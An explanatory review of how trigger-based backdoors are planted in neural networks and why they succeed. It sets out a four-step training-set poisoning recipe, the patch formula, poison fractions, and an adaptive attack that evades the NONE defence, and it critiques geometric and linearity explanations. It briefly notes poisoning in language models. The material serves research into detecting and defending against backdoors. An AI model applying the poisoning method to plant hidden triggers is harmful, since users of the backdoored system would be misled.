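# Why Neural Networks Are Vulnerable to Trigger-Based Backdoors

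## What a trigger-based backdoor is and what has to be explained

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs the network works normally. Some papers call a backdoor a Trojan. Most research on backdoors uses image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The attacker wants every picture with the trigger to receive one chosen label, the target label.

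The attack goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University. They used a traffic-sign detector and 8,612 US road images containing stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs in the training data and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

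The backdoor does some damage that average accuracy does not show. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the sticker was a picture of a bomb, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. A buyer who checks only average accuracy would still accept this network.

An attacker who could change the architecture could easily add a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe a second network that runs alongside the normal one and detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is present. But the user usually fixes the architecture in advance, so the same weights have to classify normal inputs and respond to the trigger. Training found such weights from examples alone. In the traffic-sign network, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present, so they detected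 the trigger much as the second network would have.

Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with other kinds of data poisoning and with adversarial examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, separates backdoors from poisoning that lowers overall accuracy and from poisoning that targets a few specific test samples. Adversarial examples need no tampering with training. The attacker computes a small change to one image that makes a trained network misclassify it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) stress in *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting backdoors, that such a change usually fails on other images, whereas one backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images.

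### How an attacker poisons a training set

The standard recipe has four steps:

1. Pick a trigger, a target label and a random subset of the training samples.
2. Stamp the trigger onto each sample in the subset.
3. Change the label of each stamped sample to the target label.
4. Train the network as usual on the clean and stamped samples together.

Training lowers the network's total error on its examples, and a stamped stop sign counts like any other example. Stamped and clean stop signs look the same except for the yellow square, but they have different labels. To fit both groups, the network has to make its answer depend on the square.

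The simplest trigger is a patch, which overwrites chosen pixels. Write the image as a list of numbers x, the trigger's pattern as a list t of the same length, and the mask as a list m with 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere. Then, pixel by pixel,

stamped input = (1 − m)·x + m·t.

If an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), and the mask covers the last one with a pattern value of 1, the stamped image is (0.2, 0.7, 1). The stamp erases the last pixel's original value, so two images that differ only under the patch become identical. Theorists often prefer an additive trigger, which shifts every input in a fixed direction by the same amount α, called the trigger strength, and leaves the original content underneath.

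Backdoor attacks differ in how much power the attacker needs. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process, and in some runs they had to use that control to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a weaker attacker who can only add a few samples to the training data and has no access to the learning system. A backdoor from this weaker attacker is harder to explain, because an honest trainer carries out all the training that installs it.

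### Measuring an attack

An attacker wants the backdoored network to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs to which the network assigns the target label.

An attack success rate near 10% on ten-class data usually means that the attack had no effect. If the classes are equally common and the test count includes images that already belong to the target class, an accurate network that ignores the trigger will still assign about 10% of the images to that class.

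The poison fraction π measures the attacker's effort as the share of training samples that carry the trigger and the target label. Papers calculate this share differently. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, gives it as a share of the whole training set. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives it as a share of one of two equally large classes, so its 1% is 0.5% of the whole set.

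### Linear pieces, decision regions and flat sets

Several explanations of backdoors rest on the geometry of the network's input space, in which each possible image is a point with one coordinate per pixel value. The basic part is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

y = max(0, w·x + b).

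The unit's graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. Its output is zero when the unit is off and a linear function of its input when the unit is on.

If we fix which units in a network of such units are on and which are off, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, with zeros in the rows of the units that are off, and adds constants. These steps combine into a single matrix and a single list of constants, so the network computes one linear function (strictly an affine one, because of the constants) on the set of all inputs that share an on/off pattern. That set is a linear piece, and a network built from such pieces is piecewise linear. The same holds for convolutions, since a convolution is itself a weighted sum.

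A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and so at most 2ⁿ pieces. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) calls this bound trivial and cites earlier work by Hanin and Rolnick that found far fewer pieces in practice. They found that the average number of pieces along a straight line through input space grows only in proportion to the number of units.

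A decision region, unlike a linear piece, is the set of all inputs to which the network gives the same label, regardless of which units are active. For example, suppose a network computes f(x) = max(0, x) − 1 from a single number x, and the label is "yes" when f(x) is above zero. The linear pieces meet at x = 0, where the unit switches on, but the label changes at x = 1, in the middle of a piece. In general, one decision region covers many pieces, and a boundary between labels can run through a piece. Inside a piece, such a boundary is always flat because it is where two linear functions are equal.

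A hyperplane is the set of points that satisfy one linear equation, and it has one dimension fewer than the space around it. An affine subspace satisfies one or more such equations and loses a dimension for each independent one. Handwritten digits from the MNIST collection have 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels. A one-pixel trigger fixes one coordinate, so all the stamped images lie in a hyperplane of 783 dimensions. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels fixes nine coordinates, which leaves an affine subspace of 775 dimensions. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) calls both sets hyperplanes, but only the one-pixel trigger gives a hyperplane in the strict sense. Each set is a slice with no thickness that can pass through a great many of the network's linear pieces, and neither is itself a linear piece.

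### What an explanation has to cover

The poisoned fraction of the training set can be small. In Gu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the attack worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set, and later work used much smaller fractions. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks with 0.5% to 2% of the training set poisoned, and the attack had a high success rate on many of them. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite, runs 12 attacks at poison fractions starting at 0.1%. In language models, the number of poisoned documents needed seems to barely grow as the training set gets larger.

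Many attacks at these levels fail, however. With patches 4% or 6% as wide as the image, Abad and colleagues got success rates of only about 10% on MNIST with AlexNet, an older image network. Widening the patch to 8% raised the rate to as much as 80%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the success rate with a larger network, ResNet, rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% with 1% of the data poisoned. Most layers of these pre-trained networks stayed frozen, and the researchers concluded that backdoors take hold more easily when more layers can change. A small amount of poisoned data can therefore be enough, depending on the trigger and on how much of the network can change.

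Poisoning barely changes accuracy on clean inputs. In the same experiments, clean accuracy fell by an average of less than one percentage point for every pairing of dataset and network except ResNet on the 200-class TinyImageNet, where it fell from 84.0% to 81.9% at the highest poison fraction. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as the trigger on MNIST and tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the target label to digits with the trigger at most 0.09% of the time.

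The same trigger also works on nearly all inputs that were not in the network's training data. An explanation has to account for why one small pattern outweighs everything else in images that have little in common. In one version of the MNIST attack, however, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up, so that it classified a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. This worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger. The network evidently still recognised the original digit, so the explanation can't only be that the trigger overrides the rest of the image.

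Some networks respond to triggers that nobody planted. Wang, Zhai and colleagues cite one such network, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. If these natural backdoors are common, poisoning may exploit a weakness that ordinary training already creates.

### The candidate explanations and their evidence

Five explanations are in play:

- Flat decision regions: a patch trigger moves every input onto one flat slice of input space, and piecewise-linear networks can easily give such a slice a single label, as Wang, Zhai and colleagues argue.
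- Low-variance directions: where clean images hardly vary, clean training data barely constrain the network's weights, so an attacker can set those weights almost for free. (The bottom right corner of an MNIST image, where Gu and colleagues put their pixel, is always black.)
- Feature learning: a network that adapts its internal features to the data can build a dedicated trigger detector, which lets a weaker trigger succeed, according to Seddik and Seddik.
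- Spare capacity: the normal task uses only part of what a network can represent, and the rest has room for an extra rule.
- Easily learned features: the trigger is a simple pattern that predicts its label perfectly, and training picks up such patterns readily whether or not an attacker put them there.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The flat-region account describes the shape of a backdoor once it exists, and the spare-capacity account holds that the network has room for one. Neither explains why training finds a backdoor from so few examples. The other three address that question more directly, and more than one of them could be true of the same network.

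Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. A geometric proof holds for any network that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a network. Similarly, writing a backdoor directly into a network's weights proves that the architecture can hold one, but training might never produce it. Solvable statistical models are more informative about training, since they give an exact formula for how strong a trigger must be at a given poison fraction. But these models are drastically simplified. Seddik and Seddik derive their formulas from a single artificial neuron and bell-curve data, and have to check separately whether larger networks follow them.

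Controlled poisoning experiments are the most direct test of cause, because the researcher can change one thing and retrain. Their results can depend on small details, such as the trigger's color. On MNIST, Abad and colleagues found that white patches in the corner worked as triggers and black ones mostly failed, presumably because the corner is already black.

Some studies search clean models for natural backdoors, whose triggers no attacker planted. It is hard to decide what counts as one, because a large enough patch can fool even a clean network. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that a common detection method amounts to searching for the smallest patch that fools the network, and that this relies on the unstated assumption that planted triggers are small and patches that fool clean networks are big. A natural backdoor is therefore more interesting the smaller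 its trigger is. Studies of language models add scale and practical relevance, but a text trigger is a phrase rather than a block of fixed pixels, so patch geometry doesn't directly apply to text.

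## The proof that a patch trigger corresponds to a flat region of input space

A patch trigger gives the pixels it covers the same values in every image. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang and colleagues base their explanation of backdoors on this fact. They prove a theorem that an ideal patch backdoor corresponds to one flat slice of input space, then argue informally that ReLU networks can easily give such a slice a single label. The core of the theorem is correct, but it supports much weaker conclusions about neural networks than the paper draws.

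They introduce the idea with inputs that have only three values, x, y and z. The trigger sets z to a fixed value z_t and leaves x and y alone. Stamping any input with the trigger therefore moves it parallel to the z axis onto the plane z = z_t. If the network labels the whole plane "dog", it labels every stamped input "dog". An attacker can also use z = z_t as a trigger without poisoning anything if a clean network happens to label that whole plane "dog".

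### The theorem and its two conditions

The result, Theorem 3.3 in the paper, concerns an ideal backdoor that meets two conditions:

- Complete: the network gives the target label to every input that carries the trigger.
- Precise: no other trigger works. If an input does not already have the target label, then stamping it with a different mask or pattern must never give it that label.

Both conditions apply to the whole input domain, which the paper defines as all lists of real numbers of the right length. Completeness therefore covers stamped noise as well as stamped photographs.

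Wang and colleagues state the theorem using a matrix A, which has the ones and zeros of the mask m along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying an input by A keeps the values under the patch and sets the others to zero. They write b for At, the trigger's values under the patch. The equation Ax = b holds whenever x matches the trigger under the patch, and the rest of x can be anything. If x has three values and the trigger sets the last one to 1, Ax = b means x3 = 1.

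In the paper, a backdoor region is a part of the target label's decision region that contains all the triggered inputs and no others. According to the theorem, if a backdoor is complete and precise, the set of all x with Ax = b is the network's only backdoor region.

### The proof in steps

In this notation, the stamping formula becomes x − Ax + At. The proof relies mainly on the fact that AA = A. Multiplying by A twice has the same effect as multiplying once because the mask contains only ones and zeros.

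1. Every stamped input lies in the set. Multiplying a stamped input by A gives A(x − Ax + At) = Ax − Ax + At = b.
2. Every point in the set is a stamped input. If Ax = b, then x − Ax + At = x − b + b = x, so stamping x gives back x itself. (The paper takes a slightly longer route here, through a point outside the set that agrees with x everywhere except under the patch.)
3. The set is therefore exactly the collection of all stamped inputs. If the backdoor is complete, the network gives the target label to the whole set.
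4. Any other trigger has a set of its own, with a different A or b. If the backdoor is precise, none of those sets is a backdoor region, so the original set is the only one.
5. The argument also runs backwards. If the set is a backdoor region and no other such set is, then the trigger always works and no other trigger does.

Stamping is a geometric projection onto the slice. Stamping an image a second time changes nothing, and the stamped image is the point in the slice nearest to the original, because stamping alters only the values that must change for the image to lie in the slice.

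### The unproved step from flat regions to ReLU units

The theorem does not involve layers, weights or training, so Wang and colleagues add an argument about ReLU units to connect flat regions to real networks. If all the units in a layer have positive sums for every triggered input, the layer computes a linear function of those inputs. A network that is linear on triggered inputs can produce the flat decision region that a patch trigger requires. In one backdoored image network, they observed that the units carrying the backdoor had positive sums only when the trigger was present.

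They do not prove this step, and conclude only that the backdoor's region can be a hyperplane or overlap heavily with one. They add that training is partly random, so only some runs end with a linear region. They extend the account to smooth activation functions because, according to earlier work by Goodfellow and others, training tends to make these nearly piecewise linear too.

This extension makes the account hard to test. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in networks with three activation functions that are not piecewise linear, and the attack success rate was above 99.7% each time. This result would count against the idea that backdoors come from piecewise-linear units, unless smooth units behave almost like piecewise-linear ones after training.

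### An example with three inputs

We can settle whether a backdoor needs ReLU units by working through a small classifier by hand. Suppose it has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and in clean data x3 never exceeds 0.2. The classifier outputs A if its score is positive and B otherwise. Its normal score is x1 − x2. The trigger sets x3 = 1, and the attacker wants the output to be B.

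One extra ReLU unit is enough:

score = x1 − x2 − 4·ReLU(x3 − 0.5).

On clean inputs x3 − 0.5 is negative, so the unit outputs zero and the score doesn't change. On triggered inputs the unit outputs 0.5, which lowers the score by 2. Since x1 − x2 is at most 1, every triggered input scores −1 or less, so the whole plane x3 = 1 has the single label B, as the theorem requires. For example, the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.7 and is labeled A. Stamping turns it into (0.9, 0.2, 1), which scores −1.3 and is labeled B. The extra unit is on for every triggered input and off for every clean one, much like the units that Wang and colleagues observed.

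But other functions of x3 can serve the same purpose as the ReLU term. The table compares it with three replacements. The last column assumes that x1 and x2 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that x3 is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2.

| Term added to x1 − x2 | Change in score when x3 = 1 | Largest change in a clean score | Clean inputs whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
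| −4·ReLU(x3 − 0.5) | −2 | 0 | none |
| −2 / (1 + e^(−20·(x3 − 0.6))) | −1.999 | −0.0007 | under 0.1% |
| −2·x3² | −2 | −0.08 | 2.6% |
| −2·x3 | −2 | −0.4 | 17.3% |

All four classifiers output B on the entire plane x3 = 1. The term in the second row is a smooth S-shaped curve with no linear piece, and it barely affects the classifier on clean inputs. This backdoor therefore doesn't require piecewise linearity, though piecewise linearity is sufficient and is convenient because a ReLU unit can output exactly zero on clean data.

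The purely linear term changes clean scores the most, but much of that change is avoidable. A drop of 1 would already push every triggered input to B, so −x3 would work as well as −2·x3 and would change clean scores by at most 0.2. If x3 were always zero in clean data, a linear term would not change the clean scores at all. The backdoor can have little effect on clean scores here more because of the gap between the clean values of x3 and the trigger's value than because of the shape of the function. Linear classifiers can carry backdoors for the same reason.

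The example also shows that a flat slice of input space can lie entirely inside a region with curved boundaries. With the term −2·x3², the boundary between A and B is the curved surface x1 − x2 = 2·x3², yet the plane x3 = 1 still has one label. Wang and colleagues conflate the flatness of the slice with the flatness of the boundaries when they say that the boundaries between the backdoor's region and neighbouring regions will be linear.

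A linear function doesn't guarantee a working trigger either. If the added term is only −0.5·x3, the score is linear everywhere, but triggered inputs with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 still get the answer A. The trigger has to lower the score by more than the highest normal score. This also makes the paper's choice of domain a problem. If x1 could be any real number, x1 − x2 would have no upper limit, and no fixed drop in the score would be enough. The definition of completeness makes more sense for pixel values within their legal range.

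### Objections to the theorem

The objections here are deductions from the paper's definitions, not published criticism.

The match between a patch and a slice follows from the definition of a patch. A complete backdoor gives the target label to all stamped inputs, and steps 1 and 2 show that the slice is the set of all stamped inputs. Saying that the slice has one label therefore restates the same claim in geometric terms. The proof uses only the labels the network returns, so it applies to any classifier, including a decision tree or a program that checks one pixel and returns "dog" when the pixel is white. This means it can't explain why neural networks in particular are easy to backdoor, or why a small share of poisoned data is enough.

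A more serious problem with precision is that a complete backdoor almost never satisfies it. In the three-input example, a larger patch that sets x2 = 0.3 as well as x3 = 1 puts any input on the plane x3 = 1, so the input gets the answer B. The larger patch has a different mask, so it counts as a different trigger, and the backdoor is not precise. The same thing happens whenever the trigger leaves at least one pixel free, because completeness ensures that every larger patch containing the trigger will work.

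The difficulty is even clearer with a patch as large as the image, and it arises without a backdoor. If a picture of a dog replaces a picture of a cat, the classifier outputs "dog". By the paper's definition, the dog picture is then another trigger for the label "dog". The two conditions can hold together only in odd cases, such as a classifier that gives the target label to every input, so the theorem, read literally, is about backdoors that nobody would plant.

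The target region is a slab around the trigger's plane, because the trigger still works after very small changes. A neural network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if the target label's score is clearly the highest when a pixel is 1, it will stay the highest when the pixel is very slightly darker. With the ReLU term in the example, the network labels every input B when x3 is 0.75 or more. An attacker can aim for any plane inside the slab.

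Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that in practice the attack success rate falls short of 100% and that patterns close to the planted trigger can also work, and they treat the ideal flat region as an approximation. But Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made several new triggers for backdoored image classifiers without the original trigger or the training data. They computed adversarial examples for a smoothed version of each classifier, and a person then picked out colours or cropped pieces from the results to use as triggers. They argue that a backdoor is never really a secret, because anyone with access to the classifier can find a way to exploit it.

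### A weaker reading that can be true

A weaker definition of precision avoids the contradiction. Under this definition, a backdoor is precise if no substantially different patch that covers no more pixels than the trigger works on every input. Larger patches, whole-image replacements and copies of the trigger with slightly darker pixels no longer count against precision, and a real network could satisfy the definition.

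Even so, the weaker condition can fail in simple cases. In the three-input example, setting x1 = 0 makes the score zero or less whatever the other two values are, and so does setting x2 = 1. Each is a one-value trigger for B, and each works even on the clean classifier x1 − x2. This happens because the normal task depends on only two inputs, so one of them can decide the answer alone. A single pixel is much less likely to do so in a photograph with thousands of pixel values. Finding out whether the planted trigger is the only small one requires checking each network.

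Without the precision condition, the theorem no longer guarantees uniqueness, but the proof still gives the useful result that a patch works on every input if and only if every point in its slice has the target label. This holds for both planted and natural backdoors. A detection method that searches for the smallest patch that fools a network is therefore searching for a large slice with a single label.

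However, such a search tests only part of the slice. A 3 × 3 colour patch on a 32 × 32 image leaves 3,045 pixel values free, and most settings of those values look like noise. The attack success rate is measured on stamped photographs, which make up a tiny part of the slice. Even if the rate is 100% on thousands of test images, many other inputs in the slice could still get other labels. Because the test images are not a fair sample of the whole slice, their attack success rate does not measure the share of the ideal region that the real one covers, although Wang and colleagues equate the two.

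Some successful patch backdoors don't give the slice a single label. One version of Gu and colleagues' digit attack changed each answer to the next digit up. All the stamped images lay on one slice, as the geometry requires, but the network still sorted them into ten classes, so the slice was not a single decision region. Theorem 3.3 covers only attacks with a single target label.

### Slices with more than one fixed value

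The slice is a true hyperplane for a one-pixel trigger on greyscale digits, which fixes one number, but not for most triggers on colour images. A single colour pixel fixes three numbers, one for each channel, and a 3 × 3 patch on a 32 × 32 colour image fixes 27 of 3,072.

Wang and colleagues describe the units behind a backdoor as forming a hyperplane that acts as the classification surface. A hyperplane can serve as a boundary between labels because it divides the space in two. An affine subspace with 27 fewer dimensions than the input space does not divide it, just as a wire stretched across a room does not divide the room. For most patches, the set in their theorem has too few dimensions to be a classification surface.

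One of the triggers in the experiments is a black-and-white pattern that appears at a random place in the image, so no single mask describes it. A 3 × 3 patch can sit in 30 × 30 = 900 places on a 32 × 32 image, and each place has its own mask and its own slice. For the trigger to work everywhere, the network has to give the target label on all 900 slices. The claim that there is "one and only one" region therefore fails for this trigger, even under the weaker reading of precision.

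### Triggers that do not overwrite pixels

The proof relies on AA = A, which holds only if every mask value is 0 or 1, so it does not cover blended triggers, which mix a pattern faintly into the image. With a mask value of 0.2 everywhere, a stamped image is 80% original and 20% pattern. Two stamped images still differ at every pixel where the originals differed, but by 20% less. The triggered images therefore fill a smaller copy of the whole input space with the same number of dimensions, so they do not lie in any flat slice.

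An additive trigger has a similar effect. Suppose that in the three-input example the attacker adds 0.8 to x3 where the patch would set it to 1. Clean values between 0 and 0.2 then move to between 0.8 and 1, and the ReLU term lowers the score by between 1.2 and 2. Every clean input now gets the answer B, even though the triggered inputs fill a slab rather than a plane. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with high probability, adding one fixed vector to any clean input makes a linear classifier give it the attacker's label. So a trigger can work on every clean input without moving them all onto a flat set.

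Other triggers change an image's style or bend its shape slightly, and the change depends on the image. To cover these, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) moves the flat set from the input to the network's features, the activations of one of its internal layers. The paper proposes that very different triggered images may still produce the same values in a small group of units. Those images would then lie on a slice of feature space, which the paper describes with a mask and a pattern over features, as the same group's other 2022 paper did for pixels.

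They support this with a visualisation, not a proof. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of backdoor and examined the last convolutional layer. Two axes of their plots show the main directions in which clean images vary. The third shows the overall size of the activations in the 3% of units that matter most to the backdoor. Most triggered inputs had similar values on the third axis, and clean inputs did not.

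The plots fit a flat set, but they would also fit a curved one, so they are weaker evidence for flatness than they appear. The units on the third axis were chosen for their importance to the backdoor, so some separation between triggered and clean inputs was likely from the start. Equal overall size also doesn't imply equal values. Activations of (3, 4) and (5, 0) across two units both have an overall size of 5 under the usual measure of length. Points with the same overall size lie on a sphere, which is curved.

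*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, a later paper by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, changes the claim further. Shiqing Ma, who co-wrote the original theorem, is again a co-author. The paper uses "linearity" to mean a linear relation between poisoned inputs and the target output, and it describes a hyperplane that separates backdoor behaviour from clean behaviour. This hyperplane runs between the triggered inputs and the clean inputs, whereas in Theorem 3.3 the triggered inputs lie on the hyperplane. That is a different geometric claim, and steps 1 to 5 do not prove it.

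Zhang and colleagues also treat linearity as a matter of degree. They measure it across 14 attacks and find that existing defences do especially badly against attacks that score low on it or on their companion measure, orthogonality. If backdoors with low linearity can work, then a successful backdoor need not be flat in this sense. Some trained networks show this flatness more strongly than others, and only measurements on trained networks can establish how common it is.

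## Tests of the flat-region explanation in trained image networks

The match between a patch and a flat slice holds for any classifier, so Wang and colleagues' explanation of backdoors in trained networks depends on their argument about ReLU units, whose linearity they call the root cause. In 2022 they tested this idea by looking inside backdoored networks and by building a training method meant to break up linear units. The results fit their account, but most also fit a simpler one, in which some units detect the trigger and push the network towards the target label, and the exact shape of their response matters little.

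### Activation patterns in backdoored networks

For the first test, Wang and colleagues trained a clean ResNet18 and a backdoored one on CIFAR-10. They used a training method that confines the backdoor to chosen units, so they knew which units to examine. They gave both networks clean and triggered images and plotted the sums that reach those units before the ReLU. The sums were positive only when the backdoored network received triggered images. Triggered images also produced much higher values than clean ones in two other architectures, and in each of the ResNet18 layers they plotted.

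This is good evidence that backdoored networks contain trigger detectors, but weak evidence for linearity. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input sum is negative, and a constant zero is as linear as the rising part of the function. A unit that is off for all clean images and on for all triggered ones is therefore linear within each group and bends between them.

The ReLU argument also requires every unit in a layer to stay on one linear piece for all triggered inputs, but the main histogram covers only the units chosen to carry the backdoor. Other units may still respond to whether the picture shows a cat or a truck, and some will switch on or off from one triggered image to the next.

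### Decision regions on two-dimensional data

Nobody can inspect the whole slice that a trigger defines in an image network, so Wang and colleagues used inputs made of only two numbers. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of 100 units to separate five round clusters of points. The trigger set the second number to 0.6 and left the first unchanged, so the slice was a horizontal line.

They drew the decision regions with 7.5%, 10% and 15% of the training data poisoned. As the poisoned share grew, the attack succeeded more often and the target label's region came to resemble a band along the line. Triggers with values close to 0.6 also worked. This is the slab one would expect from a continuous network, and in the picture it covers much of the ideal slice.

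The example is unusually easy, though, because it has only one free value. A modest number of poisoned points can cover the entire line, so the training data almost determine the output everywhere on it. In an image network, poisoned examples cover very little of the slice, and the network has to generalize to the rest.

A second test on the same toy data used DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much each sample can influence the weights and adds random noise to the updates. DP-SGD removed the band and left more complicated regions, but it also caused many errors on clean points. Wang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD works by breaking the hyperplane. They support this by citing other researchers who had measured more curved decision boundaries in networks trained this way.

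Their own image experiments don't support this. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, clean accuracy fell from 94.10% to 52.29%, but the attack success rate was still 99.99%. They didn't measure curvature, so we can't tell whether DP-SGD failed to curve the backdoor's region in that network or curved it without stopping the backdoor. A simpler explanation of the toy result is that DP-SGD weakens the influence of any small group of samples, including poisoned ones.

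### Removing backdoors with NONE

The most striking results come from NONE, a training method that Wang and colleagues named after "non-linearity". It repeats the following steps:

1. Train the network on the possibly poisoned data and record each unit's activations on the training images.
2. Mark the units that look too linear.
3. Remove the training images that give unusual activations in the marked units.
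4. Give the marked units fresh starting weights and continue training on the remaining images.

Across 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network, NONE reduced the average attack success rate from 93.34% to 1.91%. The best of four rival defences, DP-SGD, left an average of 30.32%. NONE also lowered clean accuracy only slightly, for example from 94.10% to 93.62% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 trigger. The attack success rate was at most 2.52% across poison fractions from 0.5% to 20%. The results have no error bars, so small differences between these figures mean little.

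It is less clear that NONE works by removing linearity. As written, step 2 of the algorithm marks a unit if its sum is positive on at least 95% of the training images. But the backdoor units in the paper's histograms were positive only on triggered images. If 5% of the images carry the trigger, such a unit is positive on about 5% of them, so step 2 would miss it.

They also describe step 2 as splitting each unit's activations into a low group and a high group and checking how cleanly the groups separate. This version would catch a trigger detector, but it tests whether a unit responds in two distinct ways, which both strongly curved and straight units can do.

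Step 3 is a bigger problem for the causal claim. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured how well NONE identifies poisoned images. Precision (the share of removed images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that were removed) were both above 98% for two attacks and three networks. For the patch attack on ResNet18, recall was 99.92%. With their default of poisoning 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, about 2 poisoned images would remain. A network trained from scratch on the remaining data would probably have no backdoor, regardless of how linear its units were.

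NONE's filter uses the most suspicious units in each layer to detect poisoned images. In one sensitivity test, Wang and colleagues varied how many units it used and kept the other settings fixed. For an attack in which every class has its own target label, the attack success rate was 1.04% with 10% of the units, 41.07% with 30%, and 71.78% with all of them. They attribute the increase to noisier detection of poisoned images. So resetting the marked units did not remove this backdoor when the filter detected poisoned images poorly. For the simpler attack with a single target label, the rate stayed near 1% throughout, which they explain by the poisoned images being easier to spot.

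Filtering alone probably isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs (passes through the training set), then on clean data only for 100 more, and the attack success rate was still 100%. Removing the poisoned images may therefore leave a learned backdoor in place, so NONE's resets probably contribute. But resetting the units that carry the backdoor would erase it whatever the shape of their response.

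Three versions of NONE would separate the effects of these steps. The first would reset the same units but keep all the poisoned images, and the second would remove those images but reset nothing. The third would do neither and would instead make the marked units less linear, so it is the only version that would test the proposed cause.

NONE fails when the trigger is large. The attack success rate was 5.18% for a 9 × 9 trigger, 32.27% for 15 × 15 and 99.82% for 20 × 20. Wang and colleagues say that a 20 × 20 trigger covers almost the whole picture and is easy to learn, but it covers only 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. The flat-region account applies to this patch just as it does to a 3 × 3 patch, and it doesn't explain why a method that removes the root cause should stop working when the patch grows.

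They also tried an attacker who controls training, expects NONE, and penalises any difference between the network's internal activations on a clean image and on its triggered version. In VGG16, another image network, the backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of the time before NONE and between 67.89% and 94.92% after it, depending on the weight of the penalty. They expected the penalty to make the backdoor less linear. If it did, a backdoor doesn't need much linearity. If it only made the activations less conspicuous, NONE had been detecting conspicuous activations rather than linearity. Both readings weaken the case for linearity as the cause.

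### Networks with smooth activation functions

If backdoors come from piecewise-linear units, replacing those units should make backdoors harder to plant. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with five activation functions. In the table, z is the unit's summed input.

| Activation function | Output | Output for large positive z | Attack success rate | With NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
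| ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0 | z | 100% | 1.07% |
| Leaky ReLU | z if positive, otherwise a small multiple of z | z | 100% | 1.24% |
| ELU | z if positive, otherwise e^z − 1 | z | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | almost z | 100% | 2.07% |
| Tanhshrink | z − tanh(z) | almost z − 1 | 99.76% | 5.11% |

The backdoor took hold almost perfectly every time. Wang and colleagues reply that smooth units are nearly linear after training.

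The formulas for these activation functions make this reply plausible. ELU is exactly linear when a unit's summed input, z, is positive. Softplus has a slope of 0.993 at z = 5 and 0.998 at z = 6, so it is nearly linear for strongly active units, as is Tanhshrink. Zhang and colleagues later measured linearity in backdoored networks and got 0.98 with Tanhshrink and 0.99 with Softplus, where 1 is perfectly linear.

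The comparison therefore could not have refuted the explanation, because all five functions have a straight or nearly straight arm, and a trigger detector's large positive sums will fall on it. A stricter test would use a function without such an arm, such as a square or a sine wave. Even that might not be conclusive, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. The researchers would also have to record the range of sums that triggered images produce and measure how much the function curves over it.

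A decisive experiment would train two networks on all the poisoned data, with the trigger unchanged. One network would get a penalty that forces its backdoor units to respond in a strongly curved way, and the control would get an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen units. If the attack fails only in the network with curved backdoor units, and clean accuracy is about the same in both, linearity helps the attack succeed. If the attack still succeeds nearly every time in that network, linearity isn't necessary.

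### Linearity and orthogonality across 14 attacks

Zhang and colleagues came closest to this in a study presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They wanted to know why defences stop some backdoors and miss others, so they ran 14 attacks against 12 defences and gave each backdoor two scores.

To compute their linearity score, they first find the units that carry the backdoor. They use Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among its contributors, to rank each layer's units by their contribution on triggered images, and keep the top 3%. They then add random noise to the input of this sub-network, record how each layer's inputs and outputs change, and fit a straight-line relation between the two. The score is the fit's R², the share of the variation in the output changes that the fit explains.

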